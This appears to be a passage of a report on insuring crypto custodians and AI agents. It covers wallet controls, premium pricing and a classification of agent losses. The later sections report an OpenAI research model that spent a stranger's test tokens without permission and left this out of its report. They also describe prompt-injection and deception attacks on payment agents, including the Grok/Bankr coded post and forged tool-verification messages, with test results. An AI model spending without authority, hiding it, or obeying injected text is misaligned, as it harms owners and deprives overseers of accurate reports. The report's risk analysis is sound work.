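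Lists of approved recipients reduce thefts to new addresses and catch typing errors. Inigo asks applicants whether they allow transactions only "from whitelisted addresses", although the usual control, as Lockton describes it, restricts where money can go. The protection depends on the procedure for changing the list. If one employee can add an address and send money to it a minute later, a thief with that employee's password can do the same.

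Delaying withdrawals reduces or prevents losses from theft only if someone monitors the queue and can cancel them. Exchange customers expect their money within minutes, so a custodian may reserve long delays for large withdrawals or the first payment to a new address.

Separation of duties prevents one employee from creating, approving, signing and sending a transfer alone. It makes theft rarer, both by staff and by outsiders who have taken over one employee's computer. The benefit disappears if an administrator can reset everyone else's passwords, so an underwriter needs to ask who controls the accounts as well as who holds the keys.

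### How much can leave a hot wallet

Hanson reported that hot and warm storage were harder and more expensive to insure than cold storage. For hot or warm storage, the underwriter wants to know how much a thief could take before being stopped.

Inigo asks for the maximum amount that could be online at any one time. The maximum matters more than the average because a thief who has broken in can wait until the balance is high. A custodian that keeps $10 million online for most of the year but $60 million during a busy week has a $60 million exposure.

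A thief can also steal more than the hot wallet held when the theft began. Customers' withdrawals drain the wallet, and the custodian refills it from cold storage. If software does this automatically whenever the balance runs low, it will also send more money to a wallet that a thief has just emptied.

Let *B* be the balance when the theft starts, *r* the amount that refills add each hour, *c* the most that can leave each hour, and *T* the number of hours before somebody stops the theft. The thief can take no more than the smaller of *cT* and *B* + *rT*. Suppose the wallet holds $20 million, refills add $5 million an hour, and the theft lasts four hours:

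| Controls in place | Most the thief can take |
|---|---|
| Automatic refills, no cap on outflow | $40 million |
| Refills need a person's approval, no cap on outflow | $20 million |
| Automatic refills, outflow capped at $2 million an hour | $8 million |
| The same cap, and staff stop the theft after two hours | $4 million |

The first two rows assume that the thief can move money as fast as it arrives, which is realistic given how fast the Binance attackers moved the XRP out. The cap works only if the thief cannot change it, so the cap must not depend on the same passwords as the wallet.

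Inigo asks for the largest single transfer a custodian can make, the largest it can make without a second approver, and any thresholds that trigger extra checks. It does not ask separately for the total that can leave in an hour or a day, which matters because thieves can split payments. If transfers under $1 million need only one approver, a thief can send 50 payments of $900,000 and remove $45 million without a second person seeing any of them. A careful underwriter would ask whether the thresholds apply to each payment or to the running total.

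Knox's question about how often assets move between storages also matters for cold storage. A custodian that refills its hot wallet every hour must use its cold keys just as often, and each use exposes them to someone. Even if an applicant describes the storage as cold, it isn't if software can use those keys without a person.

### Staff, records and emergencies

Knox reported in 2020 that insurers wanted to know what background checks a company ran on its employees. Six years later, Inigo asks how applicants vet their subcontractors but not their employees. For employees, it asks instead about training on phishing and on AI-generated fakes of voices or faces. Such training makes it harder to deceive honest staff, while background checks make theft by dishonest staff rarer. A background check would not have protected Binance from the fake job interviews that deceived one of its engineers.

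Staff who leave are also a risk. Bermuda requires custodians to be able to revoke a signer's access immediately, and says they should review everyone's access at least quarterly. Revocation stops a former employee from logging in, but not from using a copied key. If a custodian suspects someone has copied a seed, it must create a new wallet and move the assets there.

Reconciliation means comparing the custodian's records of what it owes each customer with the balances on the blockchain. It limits losses from slow thefts and bookkeeping errors by exposing them sooner, though it does not prevent theft. If an employee steals $50,000 a day through payments that look routine, daily reconciliation could limit the loss to a day or two of payments. If the custodian reconciles only at the end of the quarter, the loss could reach $4.5 million. Bermuda requires accurate records of customers' assets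 and an internal audit of a sample of transactions every quarter. A sample can easily miss the theft, so the records need checking more often than once a quarter. Inigo asks about audits and transaction monitoring, but not about how often a custodian reconciles its books.

An incident plan reduces losses by shortening the time between discovery and action. Under Bermuda's code, the plan must cover the exposure of a seed, part of a seed, or a key derived from it. A written plan is of limited use if only one person can carry it out and that person is unavailable, so Inigo asks whether the company regularly tests its plan for network intrusions. Binance had to invent procedures for revoking permissions while the theft from it was under way, which is a strong argument for rehearsing the plan.

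### What certificates prove

Inigo asks applicants to list their security certificates and gives ISO 27001 and SOC 2 as examples. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as availability and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months, which makes it much more useful to an insurer.

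A SOC 2 report is good evidence that a company does routine things, such as removing the accounts of departed staff. But the SOC 2 criteria apply to service companies of every kind and do not prescribe how to create a seed or how many people must sign a transfer. The company also decides which systems the report covers and can leave out its suppliers' controls. A custodian could therefore have a clean report that excludes the wallet software its signers rely on.

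The CryptoCurrency Security Standard (CCSS), maintained by the non-profit CryptoCurrency Certification Consortium, deals directly with keys. Auditors use it to grade how a system generates, stores, backs up and uses keys, and how the company responds when a key leaks or a keyholder leaves. The standard has three levels, and a system's weakest area determines its level, so good record-keeping cannot make up for a poor backup. Inigo asks about many of the same subjects.

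A SOC 2 report or CCSS certificate describes a custodian's system as it was during the audit, and the custodian may since have changed its code or lost half its security team. Bermuda limits how outdated this information can get by requiring audits of key management and signing at least every six months. An underwriter still can't learn from a report or certificate how much money will be online next month, or whether a tired signer will notice a false address. If a custodian has a certificate, the underwriter should ask fewer basic questions and use the time saved to examine the hot-wallet balance, the suppliers and whatever has changed since the audit.

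### Conditions that apply after the policy starts

Lockton reports that insurers may require a custodian to create a new private key when the policy begins and move its assets to a new account. An insurer cannot confirm through inspection that nobody has ever copied the old key, but a copy is useless once that key no longer controls any assets. The transfer is itself risky because the custodian has to bring its cold keys into use and send everything to an address it has never used before. The custodian can reduce that risk by first sending a small amount and checking that the new key can spend it.

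Lockton also advises custodians to tell their insurers immediately of changes, such as a co-signer moving to a new role. Suppose any two of three signers, from operations, finance and compliance, can approve a transaction, and the finance signer becomes the operations signer's manager. Transactions still need two signatures, but the finance signer can now pressure the operations signer, so the control is weaker than the one the insurer assessed.

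If the custodian forgets to report the promotion and a hacker then steals the money through an unrelated software flaw, the Insurance Act would probably prevent the insurer from refusing the claim over the missed report, because the promotion could not have made that theft more likely. Commercial policies can opt out of this protection, so the custodian should read the clause before signing. The custodian would have a much weaker case if the newly promoted manager had pressed the other signer into approving the theft.

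## How a hot wallet is priced when losses are rare and large

After inspecting a custodian's keys, signers and hot-wallet balance, an underwriter still has to set a premium. A motor insurer can base most of its price on past claims, but thefts from any one custodian are so rare that its own history isn't much of a guide to the right price, and thefts elsewhere range from thousands of dollars to billions.

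### Expected loss and loading

Actuaries usually estimate the frequency and severity of losses separately, then multiply the average number of losses in a year by the average size of a loss to get the expected annual loss. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual assumptions behind this method: loss sizes are independent of one another, follow the same probability distribution, and do not depend on the number of losses.

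The last assumption can fail for custodians. Awiszus and colleagues cite evidence that hacking losses are both more frequent and more severe at firms with weak defences. Suppose half of all custodians have a 1% yearly chance of losing 60% of their hot wallet, and the other half have a 3% chance of losing all of it. An insurer that multiplies the average chance (2%) by the average share lost (80%) expects to pay out 1.6% of the insured balances each year, but the true figure is 1.8%. Insurers deal with this by grouping similar policyholders and pricing each group separately, though narrower groups each contain fewer past claims.

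The insurer then adds a loading. Li, Su and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Digital Asset Risks with Insurance Applications*, a study for two American actuarial societies, use two common rules. In both, *L* is the loss over the policy period, E[*L*] is its expected value, SD[*L*] is its standard deviation, and θ (theta) is a number the insurer chooses:

- **Expectation rule:** premium = (1 + θ) × E[*L*]
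- **Standard deviation rule:** premium = E[*L*] + θ × SD[*L*]

Two policies with the same expected loss cost the same under the expectation rule, even if one pays small claims every month and the other pays one enormous claim every fifty years. The second policy costs more under the standard deviation rule.

Suppose a hot wallet holds $20 million and has a 2% chance each year of a theft that takes 80% of the balance. A theft costs $16 million, so the expected annual loss is 0.02 × $16 million, or $320,000. The standard deviation is $16 million × √(0.02 × 0.98), or $2.24 million, which is seven times the expected loss. With θ = 0.1, the premium is $352,000 under the expectation rule and $544,000, or 2.7% of the balance, under the standard deviation rule.

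θ reflects how much risk the insurer is willing to bear, and no formula determines its value, so two insurers that agree about the risk can quote very different prices. Li and colleagues use 0.5 as an illustration. In this example, a θ of 0.5 would raise the second premium to $1.44 million, or 7.2% of the balance.

The right loading also depends on what else the insurer covers. For 100 such wallets with independent losses, the expected total loss is $32 million and the standard deviation is $22.4 million. An insurer that applied the standard deviation rule to the whole group would need a premium of about $342,000 per wallet instead of $544,000, but most of that saving would disappear if losses tended to happen at the same time.

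Halving the amount a thief can take lowers the premium more than halving the chance of theft. If a cap on outflow halves the amount, the expected loss and the standard deviation both halve, and the premium falls from $544,000 to $272,000. If a control halves the chance of theft instead, the expected loss still halves, but the standard deviation falls by less than a third, and the premium falls only to $319,000. An underwriter can also check a cap by testing the software, but must largely guess how much a control reduces the chance of theft.

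### When nobody knows the frequency

The 2% is the weakest number in the example. The table shows how changing it affects the premium under the standard deviation rule, with θ fixed at 0.1 and the theft at $16 million.

| Yearly chance of theft | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Premium | Premium as share of balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $80,000 | $1.13 million | $193,000 | 1.0% |
| 1% | $160,000 | $1.59 million | $319,000 | 1.6% |
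| 2% | $320,000 | $2.24 million | $544,000 | 2.7% |
| 4% | $640,000 | $3.14 million | $954,000 | 4.8% |
| 8% | $1.28 million | $4.34 million | $1.71 million | 8.6% |

An insurer can rarely tell from claims data which row is right. Suppose it has followed 100 similar wallets for a year and seen two thefts. Its best estimate of the annual theft rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, which implies premiums from about $117,000 to $1.5 million. To narrow the interval to between 1.5% and 2.5%, the insurer would need about 3,000 wallet-years of data, such as ten years of data from 300 custodians. By then most of those custodians would have replaced their software, so the early data would come from systems no longer in use.

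The spread of theft sizes affects the premium much less, provided the insurer has the average right. If thefts take 80% of the wallet on average, the spread is widest when four in five take everything and the rest take nothing. That raises the premium only from $544,000 to about $571,000.

Rare losses also let an insurer charge too little for years without noticing. Suppose it covers ten of these wallets for $160,000 a year each, half the expected annual loss. It has a 36% chance of going five years without a claim. In that time it would collect $8 million and appear profitable, but a single theft would cost it $16 million.

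### What the 2024 study measured

Li and colleagues tried to replace guesses about the frequency and severity of losses with estimates from real incidents. They kept 631 incidents, from 2011 to 2023, out of a public database of more than 3,700 crypto losses. These were the ones a broad cyber policy might reasonably cover, which left out scams and negligence. Their severity model uses the 540 incidents from 2020 to 2023.

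To show how pricing would work, they built an imaginary portfolio of eight decentralised-finance protocols. These are sets of smart contracts that provide a financial service, such as lending or currency exchange, without a company holding the customers' assets. For each protocol, they estimated the chance *p* of an incident in a given month from the value of the assets it held:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α₀ + α₁ × log(asset value)

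Here α₀ sets the protocol's base rate, and α₁ measures how much the risk changes as its assets grow. The predicted chance of at least one incident in January 2024 ranged from 1.6% to 5.9%. At the same monthly risk, the chance of at least one incident in a year would be 18% to 52%.

The estimates of α₁ are too imprecise to be much use. Six of the eight are positive, which would mean that larger holdings attract more attacks, but none is statistically distinguishable from zero. Li and colleagues attribute this to scarce data and keep asset value in the model because they expect it to matter. *Economic Analyses of Security Investments on Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (Johnson, Laszka and colleagues, 2018) similarly assumes that an exchange's chance of a breach is proportional to its share of trading, based on earlier research in which busier exchanges suffered more breaches.

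The assumption is plausible and has a large effect on price. If the chance of theft doubles when the balance doubles, a $40 million wallet has four times the expected loss of a $20 million wallet, rather than twice.

Because the asset values contain so little information, the model's predictions stay close to the rates found by simply counting past incidents. One lending protocol had a single incident in its 44 months of existence, a rate of 2.3% a month, and the model predicts 2.4%. All eight protocols together had only 14 incidents.

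The choice of protocols probably pushes the estimates up. Li and colleagues picked the eight for their size and their links to other protocols, but attackers had already hit all of them. If a large number of protocols each had a true risk of 1% a month, attackers would hit about 36% of them at least once in 44 months. An analyst who studied only those would estimate a monthly risk of about 2.8%. Li and colleagues warn against applying their frequency model directly to a protocol with no past attacks, and suggest estimating a range from similar protocols. Many custodians that apply for hot-wallet cover will also have no past attacks.

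The severity model first predicts whether an attack takes all of a protocol's assets and, if it doesn't, what share it takes. The expected share lost is only 4% to 13% for the eight protocols, which held roughly $600 million to $7 billion each, because the model predicts smaller proportional losses for larger protocols.

That pattern may be partly an artefact. The database had no asset value for 336 of the 540 incidents and a value of zero for another 23. Li and colleagues treated all 359 as total losses. Most of these were probably small protocols, in which case the assumption would make small protocols look more prone to losing everything.

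With θ = 0.5, monthly premiums range from 0.16% to 1.19% of assets under the expectation rule and from 1.49% to 4.75% under the standard deviation rule. At the highest rate, twelve monthly premiums would total 57% of the protocol's assets. An annual policy for the same protocol, priced by the same rule, would cost about 23%, because independent good and bad months partly cancel out over a year. Much of the standard deviation rule's higher price therefore comes from calculating the loading monthly.

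None of these rates applies directly to a custodian. A protocol keeps its assets in public code that anyone can search for flaws, while the safety of a hot wallet depends on private keys, servers and staff. A thief who controls the signing system may also take nearly the whole balance, rather than 4% to 13% of it. A custody underwriter can use the same method but would need different data to set a price.

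### Why an average loss can be unstable

In the database that Li and colleagues used, the median loss is $1 million, the mean is $86 million and the standard deviation is about $1.6 billion. At least one incident must have cost about $30 billion or more, because the largest loss in any set is at least the sum of the squared mean and squared standard deviation, divided by the mean. That incident accounts for more than half of all the money lost, and without it the mean would fall below $40 million. An insurer's estimate of the average loss therefore depends heavily on whether it includes that incident.

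Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed because very large ones are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve. In a common model, the Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest loss in the model and α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

If α is 1, losses above $10 million are one-tenth as common as losses above $1 million, and losses above $100 million are one-tenth as common again. Losses in each tenfold range are ten times rarer but ten times larger than those in the range below, so every range adds the same amount to the average, and the total grows without limit. The average is therefore infinite, as it is when α is below 1. Every actual loss is finite, but the average of past losses never settles because a new record loss eventually raises it again.

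A policy limit makes the insurer's average claim finite, but the tail index, α, still affects what a higher limit should cost. Suppose the smallest loss is $1 million. If α is 1.5, raising the limit from $10 million to $100 million increases the average claim by about 18%, from $2.4 million to $2.8 million. If α is 0.5, the same change more than triples the average claim, from $5.3 million to $19 million.

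In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), Malavasi, Peters and colleagues examined 3,792 cyber losses from 2008 to 2020. The mean loss exceeded the median in every category. For malicious data breaches, the mean was $24.9 million, compared with a median of $530,000. They estimated the tail index from how far the largest losses exceeded a chosen threshold. Typical estimates were below 0.5, and they concluded that cyber losses "by and large" have an infinite mean.

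Crypto thefts may have a different tail, because most of the losses analyzed came from privacy violations, data breaches and identity fraud at ordinary companies. Fewer than 3% of the events in the original database had the figures the analysis needed, and large losses may be more likely to become public. Still, the record for a crypto theft rose from $1.5 billion at Bybit to $6.3 billion at Binance in twenty months, which is the kind of jump a heavy tail produces.

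*Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) used the same source of data to test how much the choice of statistical method affects the premium. There are more than 100 ways to estimate a tail index. Some discard or down-weight the largest reported losses, because early reports may be rounded, incomplete or wrong. Depending on the method, the calculated premium ranged from affordable to so high that the risk was in effect uninsurable. Discarding a large loss improves the estimate if the report was false, but if the loss was real, it removes the most important evidence about the tail.

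Even accurate data would not settle whether the average loss is finite. If the true tail index is 1, the usual estimate from the 50 largest losses will fall between about 0.7 and 1.3 in 95% of samples, so it could imply either an infinite or a finite average loss.

A single hot wallet is easier to price because a thief cannot take more than it holds, plus any refills, so it makes sense to model the share of assets lost, as Li and colleagues do, instead of the dollar amount. But insurers cover wallets of very different sizes, so one large custodian can account for most of an insurer's losses. For the eight protocols in the study, the expected loss is about $39 million a month, but losses in the worst 1% of months average more than $2.3 billion. An insurer without capital on that scale would have to set much lower limits.

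### Prices on the market in 2025 and 2026

The few published rates are for people who hold bitcoin themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that AnchorWatch, a startup that helps owners store and insure bitcoin, charged at least 0.55% of the insured amount per year for a policy backed by Lloyd's. The policy also covers "wrench attacks", in which criminals use violence to make an owner hand over the coins.

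Onramp's *The True Cost of Bitcoin Custody and Insurance* (2026) gives a range of 0.4% to 0.8% a year for separate policies of this kind. Customers also choose a deductible of 10% to 25%, so on a $5 million vault they would bear the first $500,000 to $1.25 million of a loss. Onramp sells a competing custody service and has an interest in making these policies look expensive, but AnchorWatch's starting price falls within Onramp's range.

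The rates imply that the insurers think a loss is very unlikely. Ignoring the deductible, a 0.55% premium corresponds to a total loss about once in 640 years under the standard deviation rule with θ = 0.1, or about once in 180 years with no loading. Bitcoin has existed only since 2009, so nobody could have learned either figure from experience with one type of vault.

These arrangements resemble cold storage more than an exchange's hot wallet. Hanson's 2020 broker presentation described hot storage as more expensive to insure than cold. Brokers and insurers generally do not publish hot-wallet prices, so a custodian has to ask for a quote. The 2.7% in the worked example is about three times the top of Onramp's range and seven times the bottom, but there is no public hot-wallet price to test it against.

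Even the lower rates are high compared with the cost of custody. In Onramp's example, the owner of a $5 million vault pays about $40,000 a year for insurance and $12,000 for custody. This helps explain why Komainu calls insurance for every asset in custody "prohibitively expensive" in most cases. A custodian that insured all its customers' assets at similar rates might have to quadruple its fees.

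Prices were falling before the Binance theft. Lockton's *Digital asset opportunities fuel insurer competition* reported in 2025 that most buyers were paying less for every type of cover as more insurers competed, and that crime and custody claims were limited. WTW, another broker, wrote in its *Digital Assets Insurance Market Update* (2025) that it expected further reductions. A few years of limited claims are weak evidence of low risk when losses are this rare, so competition may explain more of the fall than better security does. Average premiums in the wider cyber market also fell in 2025, by 11%, even though incidents reached a record high, according to Lockton's *Cyber Insurance Market Update*.

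### Where judgement replaces statistics

Digital assets have little loss history, as Norton Rose Fulbright notes, and AI agents have even less. Lockton reports that underwriters ask applicants how they would have responded to security incidents elsewhere in the industry, which partly makes up for the missing data. A custodian that can show which of its controls would have stopped the Bybit theft gives the underwriter some evidence about its risk, even if it has never suffered a theft itself. But the custodian already knows how that attack worked, so its answer is weaker evidence of how well it would withstand a new one.

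Good answers to an insurer's questions can lower the price. WTW finds that insurers reward clarity and maturity with more cover and a "rate advantage". The specialist broker Native has linked better terms to particular security products. According to Insurance Age's *Native launches risk collective to lower premiums for crypto and digital assets*, these include audits of smart contracts, tools that block threats on the blockchain, and disaster recovery.

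The products may well reduce theft, but an insurer would struggle to prove it from claims. To reliably detect that a product had cut the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 1%, the insurer would need roughly 2,300 wallet-years of data from customers who use it and as many from customers who don't. Any discount therefore depends on the underwriter's opinion of the product.

Overestimating a control's effect can eliminate the whole loading. Suppose the underwriter in the worked example believes that a new control has halved the 2% chance of theft, and cuts the premium from $544,000 to $319,000. If the control has no effect, the expected loss is still $320,000, so the premium doesn't cover it and leaves nothing for capital or costs.

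## How AI agents lose assets: theft, deception, mistake and disobedience

An insurer has to decide which losses to count before it can estimate how often agents lose money. Custodians lose assets mainly to thieves. Agents can lose assets to thieves too, but they can also pay the wrong amount by accident, spend money their owners told them not to spend, or make trades that their owners allowed and later regret. All of these losses appear on a blockchain as transfers with valid signatures, so an insurer cannot tell from the ledger alone which kind occurred.

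### Five kinds of loss

Suppose an online shop gives an agent a wallet holding $50,000. The agent may pay suppliers up to $5,000 each and may invest spare money in ether.

| Kind of loss | Example | What the agent's records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | A thief copies the wallet's key and takes all $50,000 | No request from the agent that matches the transfer |
| Deception | The agent pays a fraudster's fake invoice for $4,000 | A request that follows from the fraudster's message |
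| Mistake | The agent misplaces a decimal point and pays a supplier $4,000 instead of $400 | A request that differs from the bill, and no outsider's message that explains why |
| Disobedience | The agent pays a supplier $8,000 to get a faster delivery | Reasoning that mentions the $5,000 limit, then a request above it |
| Bad trade | The agent buys $5,000 of ether and the price falls 30% | A request within the instructions |

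Disobedience here means that the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions, as shown by recorded reasoning that took the rule into account before the agent broke it. This test doesn't require deciding whether software has intentions. If the records give no sign that the agent considered the limit, the $8,000 payment counts as a mistake.

### Credential theft

On 18 March 2025 an attacker took 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,200, from a wallet belonging to aixbt, an agent that comments on crypto markets. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* records that the attacker got into aixbt's dashboard at 2 a.m. UTC and queued two prompts telling the agent to transfer the ether. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the team behind the agent then paused the dashboard and moved its keys.

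The case is better classed as credential theft than as deception, because the attacker needed the break-in to place prompts in the operator's own control panel, which the agent is supposed to obey. It does share one feature with deception, in that the agent apparently made the transfer itself. The database describes the whole episode as alleged, and an insurer would want proof that the operator had not queued the prompts.

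The loss was small by the standards of wallet theft. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that the security firm CertiK tracked $268.2 million of crypto security losses in November 2026. Eleven wallet breaches accounted for $207.6 million of that, an average of almost $19 million each.

Agents' credentials can also leak in bulk. Li describes a flaw in Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and people may only read. In early 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a database key in the site's source code that exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens, which agents' software uses to log in. Anyone with the key could also rewrite the posts that agents were reading and acting on, so the leak could have enabled fraud as well as theft.

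Some thefts with an AI agent in the headline don't belong in an insurer's count of agent losses. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes malware that criminals disguised as a trading agent. It replaces the crypto wallets in a victim's browser with copies that send the passwords to the attackers. The victim is a person who installed the malware, and no agent held or lost any assets.

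### Deception

Freysa was a game in which the public paid to send messages to an agent that guarded a prize pool and could transfer it to the sender. It opened on 22 November 2024 and ended within a week, when a player persuaded the agent to misinterpret its function for approving transfers. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) counts 195 players and 482 attempts.

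No insurer would treat the prize as an accidental loss, because the organisers put it up for somebody to win. The game is useful because it provides a complete count of attempts, which is almost never available for real frauds. But one success in 482 attempts is a poor guide to the risk for an ordinary agent. Willison reports in *0xfreysa/agent* that the price of a message had reached $444.36 by the end, and that players could inspect the agent's code and instructions. At that price, about 100 messages would have cost as much as the prize. A fraudster who writes to a company's payment agent pays almost nothing per message and can keep trying, though usually without seeing the code.

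A deception on 4 May 2026 involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, and Bankr, a service that creates crypto wallets for X accounts and accepts commands through posts. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the stolen tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

The attacker posted a coded message, which Grok translated into plain English in a public reply that also tagged Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* places the weakness at the point where Grok's text entered a system that scanned public posts for commands. Grok had only translated a message, which would have been harmless if no wallet had been attached to its account. An insurer that tested either system alone might have missed the danger.

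Missing evidence and unclear ownership would have complicated an insurance claim. The attacker's message had disappeared by the time CryptoSlate looked for it. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so it is unclear who could have insured it. About 80% of the funds came back and the rest remained in dispute, leaving a net loss of roughly $30,000 to $40,000.

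### Mistake

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched an agent called Lobstar Wilde on 20 February 2026. He gave it $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and the goal of turning that into $1 million. Two days later, an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent sent about 52.4 million LOBSTAR, a token named after it. This was its entire holding and about 5% of the token's supply.

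The user may have invented the uncle, in which case any gift was the result of deception. But he asked for 4 SOL, and nothing in his request explains a transfer of 52.4 million tokens, so the excess was the agent's mistake.

Accounts differ on how the mistake happened. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) cites observers who suspected a decimal or interface error. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) instead blames a crash that erased the agent's knowledge of its balance but left its wallet intact, so it mistook its whole holding for a recent purchase. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* also mentions a session reset. The cause matters to an insurer because it affects which other customers are at risk. A decimal error could recur in any agent that uses the same interface,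 while a crash is a danger to agents that rebuild their memory badly after a restart.

The size of the loss is just as uncertain. The tokens were worth about $441,788 at the market price, but the agent put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars in a post quoted by ForkLog. The recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000. Such a token has few buyers, so trying to sell 5% of the supply drives the price down. An insurer that paid the market price could therefore pay far more than the owner would have received by selling.

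The price of LOBSTAR later rose about 32%, so anyone who held it in another wallet could have profited from the mistake. Before insuring a token like this, an underwriter should ask what else the owner holds.

### Disobedience

The best-documented case of disobedience involved tokens with little real-world value. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal research model to get a crypto trading app running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. Running the app required fees, but OpenAI had given the model neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens.

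After failing to get free test tokens, the model wrote a script that checked 362 addresses with public recovery phrases, the word lists that can rebuild a wallet's keys. It found an account with enough tokens, considered whether it had permission to use them, and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then charged the fees to that account and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI found out 91 days later, on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

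OpenAI saw the main danger in the model's reasoning, which treated a guess that nobody would be harmed as if it were the owner's consent. The case is weaker evidence that an agent would take valuable assets, since one of the model's reasons for taking the tokens was their low value. It is better evidence that unauthorized spending can be hard to detect and explain. The operator could not have learned of the spending from the agent's report, and without the internal logs an investigator could not have told disobedience from a mistake about which wallet to use.

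The model also spent a stranger's tokens rather than its operator's. If the tokens had been valuable, this would have been theft from the stranger, and the operator would have needed liability cover instead of first-party cover.

### Trades that turn out badly

An agent can lose money while doing exactly what its owner asked. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an event in which 3,505 agents traded real ether for 21 days, making about $20 million of trades. Each user funded one agent and set its strategy, but only the agent could choose ordinary trades, which were limited to 12 memecoins (tokens with no purpose beyond speculation).

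Every trade cost 2.3% in fees, so a token had to rise by almost 5% before an agent could buy and sell it at a profit. The most successful group of active users was the 87 people who set their agents' controls carefully and never used the chat function. Only 41% of them made a profit, even though no theft, fraud or malfunction was involved.

Insurers normally leave market losses to the owner because the owner took the risk on purpose and keeps the gains. Suppose an agent stakes $100 on a token that is equally likely to gain or lose $20. An insurer that refunds losses expects to pay $10 per trade. Once the premium is fixed, the owner can tell the agent to buy a token that is equally likely to gain or lose $80. The owner keeps the larger gains, and the insurer's expected cost rises to $40. A falling market would also lead most policyholders to claim at the same time. An owner who wants this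 protection can look for a put option, the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, which costs more when the asset's price is more volatile.

A bad trade is an insurable mistake if the agent departed from its owner's instructions, but not merely because it reasoned poorly. In tests before the event, 57% of the agents' decisions to sell cited trading rules that did not exist, such as "Rule A". Barton and colleagues reduced this to 3% by changing the instructions. If an owner had told an agent to hold a token, selling it because of an invented rule would be a mistake. If the owner had left the decision to the agent, the same sale would be bad judgement, and an insurer that covered it would be covering trading losses.

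A permitted trade based on a lie is harder to classify. Suppose an owner lets an agent buy any token it chooses. The agent reads a post claiming that a large retailer will accept a new token, buys $5,000 of it, and loses the full amount when the claim proves false.

This loss is better treated as a bad trade than as deception. The agent received the token it meant to buy, at the market price, in a trade its owner allowed. The lie affected only the agent's estimate of what the token was worth. The owner can argue that the lie caused the purchase and that the liar probably sold the tokens. But false claims are so common in these markets that after almost any fall in price, an owner could find one that the agent had read. An insurer that accepted this argument would soon be refunding ordinary trading losses.

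The loss would be deception if the facts were slightly different. If the post had contained hidden instructions that made the agent buy, the attacker would have chosen the trade. If the token had imitated the name of a well-known one, the agent would not have got the asset it meant to buy. A workable rule would treat the loss as deception only if an outsider's text replaced the owner's instructions or disguised what the agent was buying. Applying this rule requires a copy of what the agent read, and posts can be deleted, as in the Grok case.

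Even under this rule, the loss can be hard to measure. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested shopping agents that used Google's agent payments protocol. In ten trials without an attack, the agents behaved as the customer intended. In ten trials with a prompt injection that promoted one product, they ranked that product first every time. All the payments were cryptographically valid. A customer whose agent is manipulated this way still receives a real product, and loses only the difference in value between it and the one the agent would otherwise have chosen. That difference may be a few dollars and is hard to prove.

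### How often current models fall for deception

The largest test of payment agents replayed attacks from a public contest. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the contest, in which people tried to win money by persuading an agent at a simulated bank to pay a forbidden recipient. Uchibeke then sent the 4,371 attacks to 14 models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

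The most informative runs are those in which the agent was allowed to pay some recipients but not others, and only the model's own judgement could prevent a forbidden payment. The models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 such runs, or 0.18%. Five of the 14 models never paid one.

Only 24 of the 790 sessions in which people had written attacks, about 3%, produced one that worked on at least one model. A single session accounted for 67 of the 140 successes. About four-fifths of the successes used the same trick, a message forged to look as if the bank's own tool had already verified the recipient.

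The risk from a determined attacker is probably higher than 0.18% per attempt, because a real fraudster can read each refusal and try something else, which the replayed messages could not do. Uchibeke's company develops a check that blocks forbidden payments, so it benefits from evidence that models need one, but the result comes directly from the payments the models made rather than from anyone's opinion.

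A much smaller test placed the attacks in material that the agent came across while working. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) had two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku, each perform ten tasks with a crypto wallet. Six of the tasks contained a deception:

| Deception | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Fake invoice | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Fake trading pool | Ignored it | Ignored it |
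| Demand for a false fee | Made the trade without paying the fee | Refused the whole task |
| Free tokens that would drain the wallet | Declined | Tried to comply |
| Request to hand over ownership | Declined | Tried to comply |
| Fake service for moving tokens between blockchains | Proposed a deposit | Proposed a deposit |

The stronger model failed once in six attempts and the cheaper one three times. With so small a sample, the stronger model's underlying failure rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 64%. Both models also had information that they were working on a test network, which may have made them act more or less carefully than they would with real money.

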